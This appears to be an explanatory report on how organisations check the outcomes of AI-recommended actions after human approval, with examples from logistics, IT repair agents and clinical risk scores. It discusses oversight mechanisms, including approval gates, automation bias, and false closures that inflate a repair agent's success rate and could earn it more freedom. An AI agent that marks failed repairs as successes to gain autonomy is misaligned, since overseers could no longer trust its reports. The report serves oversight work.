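# Checking AI-recommended decisions against their outcomes after a person has approved them

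## How a recommendation is approved, recorded and later checked

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to recommend actions, such as restarting a server, refunding a customer or ordering more stock, and have an employee approve or reject each recommendation. In a fuller version of this process, the organisation also records what it expects the action to achieve, compares that with the outcome, and reopens the case if the action failed. The process is based on the assumptions that records help people notice failed decisions and that human approval improves decisions. Both assumptions need evidence, because an organisation can store approvals without checking the results, and a manager can approve recommendations without reading them.

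In an invented example, a retailer delivers 8% of its orders late. Its AI planning system recommends moving stock between warehouses and predicts that the late rate will fall to 5% within four weeks. The logistics manager approves the move for all sites. Four weeks later the rate is 6.5%, and somebody has to work out whether the recommendation was bad, whether the manager should have refused it, or whether something else went wrong. Herrmann (2026) describes a similar setting in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, where an AI component in a warehouse system decides to reorder a product. He argues that a person must be able to review the order and adjust its quantity or timing before a clerk or another system acts on it.

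### From proposal to closure

A case starts when the system recommends an action for a particular situation. A person then approves the action before it takes effect, or overrides the recommendation by rejecting or changing it. Some AI systems, called agents, carry out tasks by themselves through other software, and an agent may take an irreversible step and only then ask for approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes that as notification rather than control.

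After someone carries out the approved action, the organisation watches the result for a period called the observation window before it closes the case. The length of the window depends on how quickly a result can show, such as minutes for a restarted server or weeks for late orders. At the end of the window, the organisation does an outcome check, which compares the actual result with the expected one. If the two match, the case is closed. If they do not, or if the problem comes back later, the organisation reopens the case under rules that differ between trades. The main risk at this stage is false closure, where someone marks a failed action as a success. This can easily happen when the check measures the wrong thing, such as whether the lorries left the depot instead of whether customers received their orders on time.

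Overridden recommendations belong in the same record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that records every decision, whether or not the action proceeds, and stores the person's decision with the agent's proposal. Herrmann's example of a plant operator shows why overrides are worth recording. The operator receives an AI warning that a pump needs replacing, but she keeps a spare ready and deliberately ignores the warning to see whether the pump holds out. If she had replaced the pump at once, she could not have learned whether it was going to fail.

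Makers of medical devices must already check results in this way. ISO 13485, the international quality-management standard for such devices, requires a manufacturer to remove the cause of a fault so that the fault does not recur. Clause 8.5.2, reproduced in *ISO 13485:2016 REFERENCE*, requires a documented procedure that includes "reviewing the effectiveness of corrective action taken" and verifying that the action does not harm the device's safety or performance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) incorporated the standard into its own rules from 2 February 2026, according to its *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), and its manual for inspectors, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), lists corrective action among the elements they examine. Older guidance written jointly by regulators and industry, the Global Harmonization Task Force's *Quality management system*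 (2010), recommends quantitative criteria wherever possible and treats a recurring fault as a sign that a simple repair may not have been enough. The duty covers faults in a manufacturer's products and processes, whoever or whatever proposed the fix. It shows that a regulator can demand an effectiveness check, but it is not evidence that such checks improve decisions.

### Approval and supervision

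The phrase "human in the loop" covers both a person who approves each action and a person who watches a system that acts by itself. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) separate these roles by what happens if the person does nothing. Where the system needs approval, nothing takes effect, and they compare the person to a gate. Under supervision the system goes ahead, and they compare the person to a switch that can stop or redirect it. They illustrate the difference with a well-known scale of automation levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux see this as a change of kind, although the scale treats it as one more step towards automation. If a logistics manager is away from her desk, a system that needs approval waits for her, while a system with a veto window moves the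 stock once the time runs out.

Under this definition, a compulsory sign-off is still a gate however routine it becomes, because the definition covers who can block an action but not whether anyone thinks about it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if people approve as a formality, the system is more autonomous than the company's policy says.

One cause of empty approvals is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that, under the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee AI systems are expected to stay alert to this bias. It also points out that agents now send approval requests to their own users, so the person who wants the task finished is also supposed to catch the agent's errors. Employers can make the problem worse by setting productivity targets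 that reward accepting AI output quickly over engaging with it critically (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026).

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes measuring how long approvers take, how often they edit a proposal and how often they reject one. These figures are hard to interpret alone, because reviewers should reject few proposals from a system that gives sound advice. The paper therefore also proposes a more direct test, in which the organisation slips materially incorrect proposals into the queue, blocks them from taking effect, and counts how many the reviewers notice.

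People's attention is also limited, which is a reason to ask for approval sparingly. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public corpus of agent loops (specifications for how an agent should repeat and check its work) and found human approval in 36% of them, concentrated on actions that were destructive, financial, external or in live systems. It advises putting the checkpoint on the irreversible step, because users trust plausible-looking plans too readily.

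A check after the event is weaker than either role in one respect, because it cannot change a decision that has already taken effect. Baum and Laux observe that someone who reviews logs each week can only influence how the system behaves later. Reopening a decision partly overcomes this limit by forcing a new decision about the same problem. How much the new decision can repair depends on the action. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) classes actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible. Disclosing a secret is irreversible, for example, whereas the retailer can still send stock back.

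### What the record has to hold

An ordinary audit log might record an approval in a single line with the manager's name, the word "approved" and the time, 09:14 on 1 March. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) treats a signed approval, with its place in the sequence of events, as evidence that somebody recorded an approval and as a guard against later denial or alteration. An auditor can use the line to confirm that approval came before execution, but it doesn't record what the manager saw or what she hoped to achieve.

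A TechTarget article on AI-supported business decisions makes a similar distinction between an audit trail and a decision trail. An audit trail covers what happened, when, and who did it. A decision trail also covers the evidence, the AI output, what the reviewer actually saw, and what the reviewer accepted or changed. The article's list of elements ends with the final decision, its owner and the preservation of the records. The list doesn't include the expected or actual result, so a company could keep every record on it and still not know whether its decisions work.

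An intervention record closes that gap by storing what the system recommended, who approved it, what people did, the result they expected and the actual result. The table shows a completed record for the stock case.

| Field | Entry in the stock case | Use to a later checker |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and system version | Move stock at all sites; planner version 4.2 | Shows whether one version keeps giving bad advice |
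| Evidence shown to the approver | Demand forecast, stock levels and late rate for each site | Shows whether the approver could have seen a fault |
| Expected result | Late orders down from 8% to 5% by 29 March | Fixes in advance what counts as failure and when to look |
| Approver's decision and reason | Approved for all sites; forecast fits last spring's orders | Helps to tell a considered approval from a reflex |
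| Action as carried out | Stock moved at sites that handle half of the orders | Exposes any gap between approval and action |
| Result | 6.5% late overall; 5% where stock moved, 8% elsewhere | Allows the comparison with the expected result |
| Link to reopened case | New case for the remaining sites | Keeps a repeat failure from looking like a fresh problem |

The evidence field needs the most care, because an approver often works from a summary that the AI system wrote. Bhadane and colleagues describe a hypothetical insurance case in which a program finds three separate exceptions to the underwriting guidelines. An AI agent condenses them into "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy, and a junior underwriter approves it based on that summary. If the insurer keeps only the summary, nobody can later discover what it left out, so the record must include both the underlying facts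 and the version the approver saw. In this case it must also include the underwriter's level of authority, since the insurer's rules required a senior signature for a property worth $8.2 million.

For the action field, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires each part of the system that enforces a decision to report whether it carried out its instructions. The architecture also stores the whole decision, including any change to the original proposal, which a record of outcomes alone would omit.

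The result field can mislead if it contains only the word "verified". *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends recording who verified the result, what evidence they used, how separate they were from the actor, and what rule ended the check. The retailer would do better to take its rate of late deliveries from delivery scans than from the planning system that predicted the improvement.

### Four causes of a bad result

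A missed target can come from a wrong recommendation, a poor approval, faulty execution or changed circumstances, and each needs a different fix. Similarly, Herrmann argues that people can propose useful changes to AI systems in general only when they know whether the weakness is in the sensors, the interpretation of the data, the decision or its implementation.

The recommendation may have been wrong if people carried out the approved action in full and conditions held steady, but the actual result in the record still fell short of the expected one. A single miss proves little about a forecast, but a checker can use the version number to find all the cases in which the same version gave similar advice.

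When a recommendation is wrong, the approval is usually poor too, since an alert approver would have stopped it. The evidence field shows whether the error was visible at the time or nobody could have caught it. If the manager's screen showed that a warehouse was about to close for repairs, both the plan and her approval were at fault. An approver can also spoil a sound recommendation by changing it, which a reviewer can see by comparing the record of her decision with the original proposal.

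Faulty execution appears as a difference between what the approver allowed and what people or machines then did. Without the action field, reviewers can't identify this cause and tend to blame the recommendation.

Changed circumstances are harder to identify because every earlier step may have been correct. In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, an insurer lets an AI agent settle claims by itself as long as the payout is under $5,000. The agent agrees to pay $4,800, but before the money goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires a senior signature. The approval was valid when given but no longer covers the payment. To detect this, the record must preserve the facts, policy version and authority behind the approval, so that a program or a person can compare them with the present state immediately before the action. The team replayed 42 scripted cases, in which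 later events invalidated 15 approvals. Their system held back 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system was built never to recheck approvals, so, as they acknowledge, the replay demonstrates the mechanism but cannot show an advantage over other designs. Two of the four authors also give addresses at runctrl.ai, which suggests a commercial interest.

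Such a controller can detect missing facts, contradictions and outdated approvals. Bhadane and colleagues concede that it cannot determine whether a well-supported assessment is wrong, so somebody has to check the assessment against the result.

### The stock case, worked through

The retailer's overall late-order rate of 6.5% is the average of two groups of sites, each handling half of the orders. At the sites that moved their stock, 5% of orders now arrive late, while the rate at the sites that moved nothing has stayed at 8%.

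The manager had approved the move for every site, so the whole shortfall came from the sites that did not carry it out as approved. If those sites had also reached 5%, the retailer would have hit its target. A faulty recommendation would more likely have produced a disappointing rate at the sites that followed it. If the manager had approved the move for only half of the business, the same figures would suggest that her decision caused the shortfall. If flooding had closed the roads to the other sites, it would be partly responsible, and the record should include the reason the lorries did not go. Someone who saw only the overall rate could easily make the mistake of closing the case because late orders had fallen, or of discarding the recommendation because it had missed its target.

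This does not yet prove that moving the stock caused the improvement. The sites that acted may have been the ones with spare staff or falling demand, so their late rate might have dropped anyway. The other sites serve as a rough comparison group for estimating what would have happened without the move, but nobody has shown that they are similar to the sites that acted. The move may also have affected them. If the stock came from their warehouses, losing it could have kept their late rate at 8% when it would otherwise have improved, and there may be no spare stock left to repeat the gain.

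The inference would be even weaker with few orders. With 200 orders in each period, a fall from 8% to 5% means 10 late orders instead of 16, a difference that chance can easily produce. The inference also depends on each group's starting rate. The inactive sites stayed at 8% and the overall rate began at 8%, so the active sites must also have started at 8%, provided that the split of orders did not change. Without those starting figures, it would be possible that the active sites had always run at 5%, while the inactive sites had improved from 11% to 8% with no stock moved.

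The retailer should reopen the case for the sites that did nothing. If it picks some of them at random, moves stock there and leaves the rest alone for another four weeks, it will test the recommendation more fairly than the original rollout did.

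## Repair agents in IT operations: checking a fix and reopening it

Companies that run large websites and data systems have begun to use AI agents to diagnose and repair faults. IT operations is a good place to study outcome checks because it is usually clear within minutes or hours whether a repair worked, and monitoring software already collects the measurements a checker needs. In some of the designs, a person also approves risky repairs, but the agents in the experiments described below act alone, so the results don't show whether approval improves decisions.

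### The cycle behind the designs

Self-repairing software derives from a control cycle called MAPE-K, short for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. *Autonomic Microservice Management via Agentic AI and MAPE-K Integration* (Esposito, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2025) applies the cycle to microservices, the small programs that together make up one application. Sensors collect data such as error logs and response times. The managing software analyses the data for anomalies, plans a response and executes it, for example by changing a setting. All four steps use a shared store of data, models and policies.

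The paper's agent may take low-risk actions, such as clearing old logs, and medium-risk ones, such as adding memory, by itself. High-risk actions, such as system upgrades, count towards a limit at which the agent must stop and call a person. If a company sets that limit above one, the agent can take some high-risk actions before it has to call anyone. The paper proposes this framework but does not test it.

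The cycle has no separate verification step. After executing a repair, the software returns to monitoring, and a recurring fault looks like a new one unless something links it to the earlier repair. Newer designs add a check on each repair and a memory of each case.

### A self-healing data pipeline, step by step

A data pipeline is a chain of programs that moves data from its source to a report or a model. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that detects a failure, groups related alerts into one incident, diagnoses it, plans a repair, seeks approval, carries out the repair, verifies it and records what happened. In one worked example, another team renames a column from "customer_id" to "cust_id" and a check at the start of the pipeline fails. One agent traces where the data goes next and finds 14 data models and two dashboards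 at risk. Another compares the new format with that of the last successful run, identifies the renamed column and retrieves a similar incident from four months earlier.

A planning agent then chooses from a list of permitted repairs. If none fits, it may only give the on-call engineer a summary of the investigation. Each permitted repair has a risk tier that determines who must approve it. The sample policy has four entries.

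| Action | Risk | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun a failed task | Low | Automatic, up to five times a day for each pipeline |
| Refill a missing portion of data | Medium | One person approves, and the agent's confidence in its diagnosis must be at least 0.8 |
| Return to an earlier software release | Medium | A person reviews the reversal as a code change |
| Alter the structure of stored data | High | The agent only recommends, and a person makes the change |

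The confidence rule is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of its own confidence. Eshun and colleagues warn that a language model will produce a fluent explanation of a failure even when the evidence doesn't support it. They ask for cited evidence and calibrated confidence as safeguards.

An engineer receives the repair for the renamed column as a pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague reviews before it joins the main code. She sees the exact lines that will change, which is better than approving a summary, but the lines alone don't show whether the diagnosis is right. After she approves, automated tests run and separate execution software applies the change and refills the affected data. The agents have no direct access to the command line, so they cannot run a different repair.

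A verification agent reruns the check that first failed and watches the pipeline's health during the observation window, which this design calls a soak period. If the pipeline stays healthy, the agent closes the case. Otherwise, it passes the case to a person. The system stores the whole episode, from the symptoms to the final result, for use in later diagnoses.

Eshun and colleagues describe the design as prescriptive. They provide a small demonstration program but no results from a working deployment. They expect people to start approving actions without properly checking them once the agent is usually right, and suggest that people regularly review a sample of its diagnoses and automatic actions.

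### Recoveries that the repair did not cause

Each stored episode has a label showing whether the software verified the recovery by itself or a person confirmed it, because faults sometimes end by coincidence. If an agent restarts a program just as a supplier's overloaded service comes back online, the error rate falls and the restart appears to have fixed the fault.

Suppose 30 out of every 100 stalled programs recover by themselves within the soak period, and restarting them makes no difference. An agent that restarts all 100 will store 30 verified successes, which later agents will retrieve as precedents. The label lets those agents give these successes less weight than cases a person has reviewed. A person's confirmation adds evidence only if she looks into why the fault ended, since glancing at the same healthy dashboard repeats the software's check. A comparison group of similar stalled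 programs that nobody touched would be better evidence than either label.

A successful repair can also make a wrong diagnosis look right. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 simulated failures, with three runs for each. After a wrong initial diagnosis, the agents still repaired the system 22% to 62% of the time, depending on the agent, the model and the conditions. Some matched a symptom to a familiar remedy without understanding the cause, while others kept trying until something worked. If a record stores a wrong first diagnosis beside a verified repair, readers may assume the diagnosis was verified too, so the diagnosis needs a separate label.

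Precedents create a further difficulty in another pipeline example, where a rented server shuts down in the middle of a job and leaves a task stuck. The agent finds three identical incidents, all cleared by rerunning the task, and reruns it without asking anyone. The design also allows such a pattern to become a fixed rule that needs no language model. That is sensible if sudden shutdowns are an accepted drawback of cheap servers. But the same history could also mean that three repairs left the cause in place, which is how the medical-device guidance treats a recurring fault. To distinguish the two cases, the record must state whether the rerun was meant to clear the current stall or to prevent another.

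### Automatic reversal in a cloud network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that repairs routers, switches and other network equipment at a major cloud provider and is designed to limit the damage from a bad repair. Before each action, the software estimates the "blast radius", meaning the services and customers that would suffer if the action failed. It also checks whether other equipment could carry the load and whether repairs already under way could make things worse. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the software blocks the action and alerts a person.

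The software saves a device's configuration before changing it. Afterwards, a verification agent compares the device's state with the one predicted in the plan and monitors whether the problem returns. If the check fails or the network's health deteriorates, the system restores the saved configuration without asking anyone.

How much approval the agent needs depends on its past results. At the lowest level it only gives advice, and at the next it acts after a person approves. At higher levels it acts first and is reviewed later, or acts alone on approved types of incident. Promotion depends on measures such as its success rate, how often the system reverses its actions and how often people override it. A run of failures on one type of incident demotes it for that type. False closures, where an incident is closed but not fixed, are especially harmful because they raise the success rate and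 could earn the agent more freedom.

Malik, who works at Microsoft Azure Networking, reports that the system resolves over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help. He puts unnecessary repairs below 5% and says resolution times fell from hours to minutes. These are his own production figures, reported without incident counts or a comparison design. Resolution may be faster partly because the chosen incidents were easy, and he gives no figure for faults that returned after the observation window. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on the reliability of such systems, found that every production report it reviewed on AI repair agents came from the operator that had built the agent, and that nobody had independently replicated the results.

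Malik also reports that only a small percentage of actions were automatically reversed. This can't show that the mechanism works, because software that misses harmful changes will also reverse few of them. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes a more informative test, using hypothetical numbers. A tester makes 20 harmful changes and 20 harmless ones, and the software reverses 18 of the harmful changes and 2 of the harmless ones. It has therefore caught 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly reversed 10% of the harmless ones.

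At those rates, most of the software's reversals would be unjustified on a network where harmful changes are rare. With 10 harmful changes in every 1,000, it would reverse 9 of them and 99 harmless ones, so only one reversal in twelve would be justified.

### Reversal and compensation

Reversal restores an earlier state, while compensation is a new action that makes up for something nobody can undo. An engineer can reverse a change to a router's configuration by loading the saved copy. If a faulty pipeline has emailed wrong invoices to customers, restoring the database won't recall the emails, so the company has to send corrections and perhaps refunds. A refund has its own expected result, so it needs its own outcome check.

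Malik's design requires every action to be reversible. This is realistic for device settings, but reversing a bad setting does not restore the calls and downloads it interrupted. A reversal can also cause damage if engineers have changed the same router since the repair, because loading the older copy of its settings erases their changes.

Some measurements suggest that being able to undo a failed repair helps. Stratus, a research agent, can return a system to a safe state after a failed attempt, and *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* reports that it succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks. In tests by Clark and colleagues, Stratus had the highest repair rate, 78.5%, which they attribute to undoing and retrying. The agents also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that feature. When the testers added unrelated disturbances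 to the system, Stratus fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code, a general coding agent running on the same model, reached 76.3%. The testers saw all the agents pursue the first plausible anomaly they found, and undoing a repair does little to help an agent that is working on the wrong fault.

### Rules for reopening a case

An organisation has to decide in advance what will reopen a case. The return of the original alert is an obvious but weak trigger, because a repair can silence the alert without fixing the defect. Clark and colleagues note that in an older benchmark, ITBench, a simple loop that keeps restarting programs could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems in this way. Measuring what customers experience, including in neighbouring services, is safer. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of software incidents, describes a case in which staff resolved a partial outage, but unnoticed problems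 in other services then caused a cascading failure.

The observation window should be longer than the fault takes to recur, and it should include the busiest part of the day if the fault depends on traffic. However, more unrelated events happen during a longer window, which makes the result harder to attribute to the repair.

When a fault returns, staff can reopen the old case or start a new one with a link to it. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten repair methods, two of which show the weaknesses of these conventions. A scripted method starts a new incident when a program raises another alert after its case is closed, so the repetition is easy to miss without a link. A method built on the alert platform Keep leaves each incident open for the whole test, so a second, unrelated fault in the same program is added to the first one's record. A reasonable compromise is to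 reopen the case if the same fault returns within the window, and to open a linked case if it returns later or the cause is uncertain. Microsoft already has links of this kind, and *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (2024) used a year of them from five services, including Outlook and Teams.

A second attempt at a repair should need fresh approval. The engineer who approved the first restart presumably expected it to fix the problem, and that reason no longer holds once the fault returns. Reversing the repair can be an exception, because the engineer can approve the reversal in advance, together with the original action.

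Retries need a limit, like the five reruns a day in the pipeline design. They also need a check on whether the first attempt took effect, because an agent that loses its connection may repeat an action that already succeeded. *UndoBench* (2026) tests such a rule. An agent that had switched cloud traffic to another route could look up the route, see the change and avoid repeating it. It had no way to check whether a customer's service tier had been renewed, so it did not retry the renewal. In one set of trials with commercial models, agents that checked first recovered about as often as agents that retried without checking (77.3% against 78.4%).

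Repeating the same fix is sometimes the right choice for a while. In another incident in *Failures and Fixes*, staff switched to a backup by hand several times an hour until they had fully resolved the problem. The record should describe such a measure as temporary so that nobody later mistakes it for the repair.

A failed fix should stay in the system's memory with its label changed from verified to failed. If the software deletes it, the next agent has no record to keep it from repeating the mistake. Other cases that were closed because of that fix should also be reviewed.

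### A memory fault that returns after two hours

In an invented example, a program is allowed up to 512 megabytes (MB) of memory. It starts at 32 MB, but because of a bug it fails to release 4 MB every minute. After 120 minutes it reaches the limit and crashes. An agent restarts it at 09:00, which clears its memory but doesn't fix the bug.

| Time | State of the program | With a 30-minute window | With a 24-hour window |
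|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Restarts with 32 MB in use | Observation begins | Observation begins |
| 09:30 | 152 MB in use, no errors | The case closes as a success | Observation continues |
| 11:00 | Crashes at 512 MB | The crash starts a new case, and the agent restarts the program | The outcome check fails and the case reopens |

The 30-minute window produces a false closure because it ends before the program crashes again. If the policy approves restarts automatically, the agent will also restart the program at 11:00, 13:00, 15:00 and 17:00. A limit of five restarts a day prevents another when the program crashes at 19:00. By then the memory holds five verified successes and the agent's success rate is 100%, although the program crashed again after every restart.

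Under the 24-hour window, the case reopens at 11:00 with one failed restart on record. An engineer can look at the memory graph, trace the bug to the previous day's release and approve a rollback to the older version. A new 24-hour window then begins for that repair.

Measuring memory use could have caught the fault without a longer wait. At 09:30 the program was already using 120 MB more than at the restart, and a straight line through those readings predicts the crash at 11:00. This works only if somebody has thought to include memory in the check. A longer window needs less foresight, but a 24-hour window would still miss a bug that takes three days to fill the memory.

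### Tests that wait to see whether a repair holds

Tian and colleagues score repairs by a similar standard. An agent gets no credit if a restart clears a symptom but the symptom returns while the fault is still active. They ran three web applications and injected around sixty faults into each over an hour, so that about six were active at any time. The benchmark removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes. An agent that had acted just before then could appear to have fixed the fault, so they count only repairs made before the removal. They also ran the same schedule of faults without an agent for comparison.

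None of the ten methods repaired more than 2.4% of the faults on average. Depending on the method and model, users experienced between 77% and 151% as many failed or slow requests as with no agent, so some agents made the service worse. Small differences mean little because each comparison relied on a single recording without an agent.

A case status can be badly misleading. The scripted method marks an incident as resolved once its action has run successfully, without checking that the service has recovered. Only 4 of its 179 actions were on a program whose fault was later repaired.

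The 2.4% comes from a stress test that used inexpensive models and gave the agents less than two minutes for each round of work. Under lighter loads, and with faults that stayed in place until the end, one of the same agents repaired 50% of faults when there were five and 18% when there were ten. Tian and colleagues treat that comparison as qualitative because other conditions also changed. Clark and colleagues found repair rates of 40% to 79%, but their agents handled one failure scenario at a time and had up to 30 minutes.

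### How often incidents come back

No large cloud provider appears to publish the share of its incidents that it reopens. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) gathers 950 public incident reports from five large systems, including Google Cloud, GitHub and Azure, and extracts 911 root causes and 832 repair strategies. The dataset is useful for studying what went wrong and how staff responded, but its count of repair strategies doesn't show how many repairs lasted.

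The closest figures come from Microsoft's email service. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) covers 653 incidents from one year. Engineers assigned 163 of them to a new category of cause, so about three quarters belonged to a category the engineers had seen before. Among incidents that recurred, 93.8% did so within 20 days.

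These are not reopening rates, because the same kind of incident can return either because a repair failed or because an outside service broke down again. One category came from customers entering an invalid setting, and different customers may have made the same mistake.

The intervals can still help in choosing a window. Network problems cut off an authentication service 22 times within a week, or about every eight hours, and a 24-hour window would catch most of those returns. The invalid customer setting caused 11 incidents in 15 days, an average gap of a day and a half, so the same window would miss many of them. A company with a similar pattern could keep the 24-hour window for closing cases and also search the previous 20 days for related cases whenever a new incident arrives.

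## Clinical risk scores: when treatment changes the outcome being checked

Hospitals use risk scores to estimate how likely a patient is to suffer a particular harm, such as kidney failure or an unplanned return to hospital. A threshold turns the score into a recommendation, because clinicians consider preventive treatment for anyone above it. If the treatment works, the predicted harm does not happen, so a correct warning and a false alarm can leave the same result in the patient's notes. (Some decisions hide the outcome altogether, as when a judge detains a defendant who then has no chance to miss a court date.)

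The studies below examine whether a hospital can tell from patient outcomes that a risk score has failed, and what it must record to do so. Most are simulations or mathematical arguments, and none tests whether a clinician's approval improves the recommendation.

### How treatment changes the observed rate

Let r be the flagged patients' risk without treatment and p the share of them who receive it. RR is the relative risk, meaning the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. A relative risk of 0.5 means that treatment halves the risk, and a relative risk of 1 means that it does nothing. If the treated and untreated patients started with the same risk, then:

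observed rate = r × [p × RR + (1 − p)]

Suppose a score flags 200 patients and correctly predicts that their risk without treatment is 30%. Clinicians treat 75% of them, and the treatment halves the risk. The observed rate is 30% × (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25) = 18.75%, so about 38 patients have the outcome instead of 60. A checker who compares this rate with the predicted 30% will wrongly conclude that the score overpredicts.

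If the treatment does nothing, the bracket equals 1 and the observed rate is 30%. The score then looks perfect, and the check does not show that 150 patients received a useless treatment.

A score that overpredicts can produce the same overall rate of harm as the accurate one. If the true untreated risk is 18.75% and the treatment has no effect, 18.75% of the patients suffer the harm, as in the first case. A record of who received treatment distinguishes the three cases.

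| Group | Accurate score, treatment halves the risk | Accurate score, useless treatment | Score overpredicts, useless treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 patients | 18.75% | 30% | 18.75% |
| 150 treated patients | 15% | 30% | 18.75% |
| 50 untreated patients | 30% | 30% | 18.75% |

The checker can use the untreated patients' outcomes to tell whether the score was right, and compare the two groups to tell whether the treatment helped. Without the treatment record, the checker has only the top row, and collecting more outcomes would only make that row more precise. This is the best argument for keeping intervention records, but it holds only if the two groups are comparable.

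### When treated and untreated patients are comparable

Clinicians do not choose at random whom to treat. Suppose they identify the sicker patients among the 200 and treat them. Without treatment, the risk would be 36% in this group and 12% in the other, which still averages 30% across all 200, as the score predicted. Treatment halves the sicker group's risk to 18%, but this is still higher than the 12% risk among the untreated patients. The treatment now seems harmful and the score seems to overpredict badly, although both work.

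Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, give an example from PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, the model estimates a five-year risk of 15%, but this falls to 11% if a user changes only the medication entry to "no". People on such medication have often had a diagnosis of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and which the model leaves out, so the lower estimate is no reason for her to stop taking the drug. Rebuilding the model from untreated people alone would not help, because it would still give her about 11%, the risk of people healthier than she is.

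For a fair comparison, patients with the same recorded characteristics must have the same risk without treatment, whether or not they received it. There must also be enough untreated patients at each level of risk, and staff must define treatment and follow up outcomes in the same way for both groups. A hospital can check the last two conditions from its records, but it cannot fully check the first, because a doctor may have treated someone who looked unwell without recording that the patient looked unwell. The evidence and reasons kept in an intervention record provide some of this missing information, but not all of it.

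The same problem can affect a score before anyone uses it. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home based on that prediction would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

### A running check on untreated patients

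Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, developed a way to monitor a score while clinicians act on it. It adapts the cumulative-sum chart, a quality-control method that dates from 1954. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. Select the patients who received only standard care, since extra treatment has not changed their outcomes.
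2. Use an initial batch of them to learn how often harm normally occurs at each level of predicted risk.
3. For each later patient, count harm as 1 and no harm as 0, and subtract the expected risk.
4. Add up these differences from every possible starting point and keep the largest total in either direction, because nobody knows when a fault began.
5. Raise an alarm when that total crosses a limit. To set the limit, simulate many series of patients in which nothing has changed, and choose a limit that only a small share of them, such as 10%, ever crosses.

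If the expected risk is 30%, each patient who suffers the harm adds 0.7 to the total, and each patient who avoids it subtracts 0.3. When three in every ten patients are harmed, these cancel out. If the true risk rises to 50%, every ten patients add 2 on average (5 × 0.7 − 5 × 0.3), and a hundred patients add 20. A lasting error like this keeps adding to the charted total until it crosses the limit, while one bad week has little effect.

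Feng and colleagues show that the chart can leave out treated patients under either of two assumptions. The first is the condition described above, that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same untreated risk whether or not clinicians treat them. The second allows clinicians to use unrecorded information, provided that the resulting bias stays constant over time. Suppose that, at a given score, the rate among untreated patients is always 5 percentage points below the rate for all patients. If everyone's risk rises by 10 points, the untreated rate does too, so the chart can detect the change, but it cannot show whether the score was accurate to begin with.

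The constant-bias assumption fails if clinicians notice the score getting worse and start relying more on their own judgement. In the worst simulated case, where clinicians made this shift at the same moment the score began to fail, the chart's power (its chance of detecting a real fault) dropped by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider that timing unlikely, because clinicians would have to know exactly when the failure began.

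### How too much trust can delay an alarm

The method learns only from untreated patients, so it has little data wherever clinicians treat almost everyone. Feng and colleagues simulated three levels of clinician trust in the score. With no trust, treatment was unrelated to the score. With calibrated trust, clinicians treated patients at a rate equal to their predicted risk. With over-trust, they treated nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50% and almost nobody below it.

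When the score went wrong for both low-risk and high-risk patients, greater trust in it had little effect on detection time and may even have shortened it. When the error was largest among the highest-risk patients, greater trust delayed detection substantially, because few of those patients remained in the untreated group. Automation bias can therefore weaken the outcome check as well as the approval.

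Retraining the model while monitoring it also delayed alarms in the simulations. After a large change in patients' risk, the median delay was 80 patients. After a small change, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, since retraining had often corrected the model first. A late alarm can mean that a fault is hard to detect or that retraining has already corrected it.

### The test on nausea after surgery

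Feng and colleagues also applied the chart to the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. They trained a model on patients from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after an operation, and counted patients who had received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated. They used the first 200 patients to set up the chart, and monitoring began in mid-December 2019.

The chart raised an alarm in late 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it had started to climb in May. Feng and colleagues offer several possible reasons: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave the drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many people's health. The chart cannot be used to distinguish between these causes, so they recommend that a quality team investigate any such alarm.

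This is modest evidence for the method. It consists of one alarm from a chart with a 20% chance of a false alarm, and nobody independently established what had gone wrong. The test was also retrospective. Clinicians were not acting on the model's predictions, so it did not reproduce the feedback that the method is meant to handle. The analysis assumed that patients with the same predicted risk were equally prone to nausea whether or not they received extra drugs. That is doubtful, because anaesthetists probably give more drugs to patients they expect to be sick.

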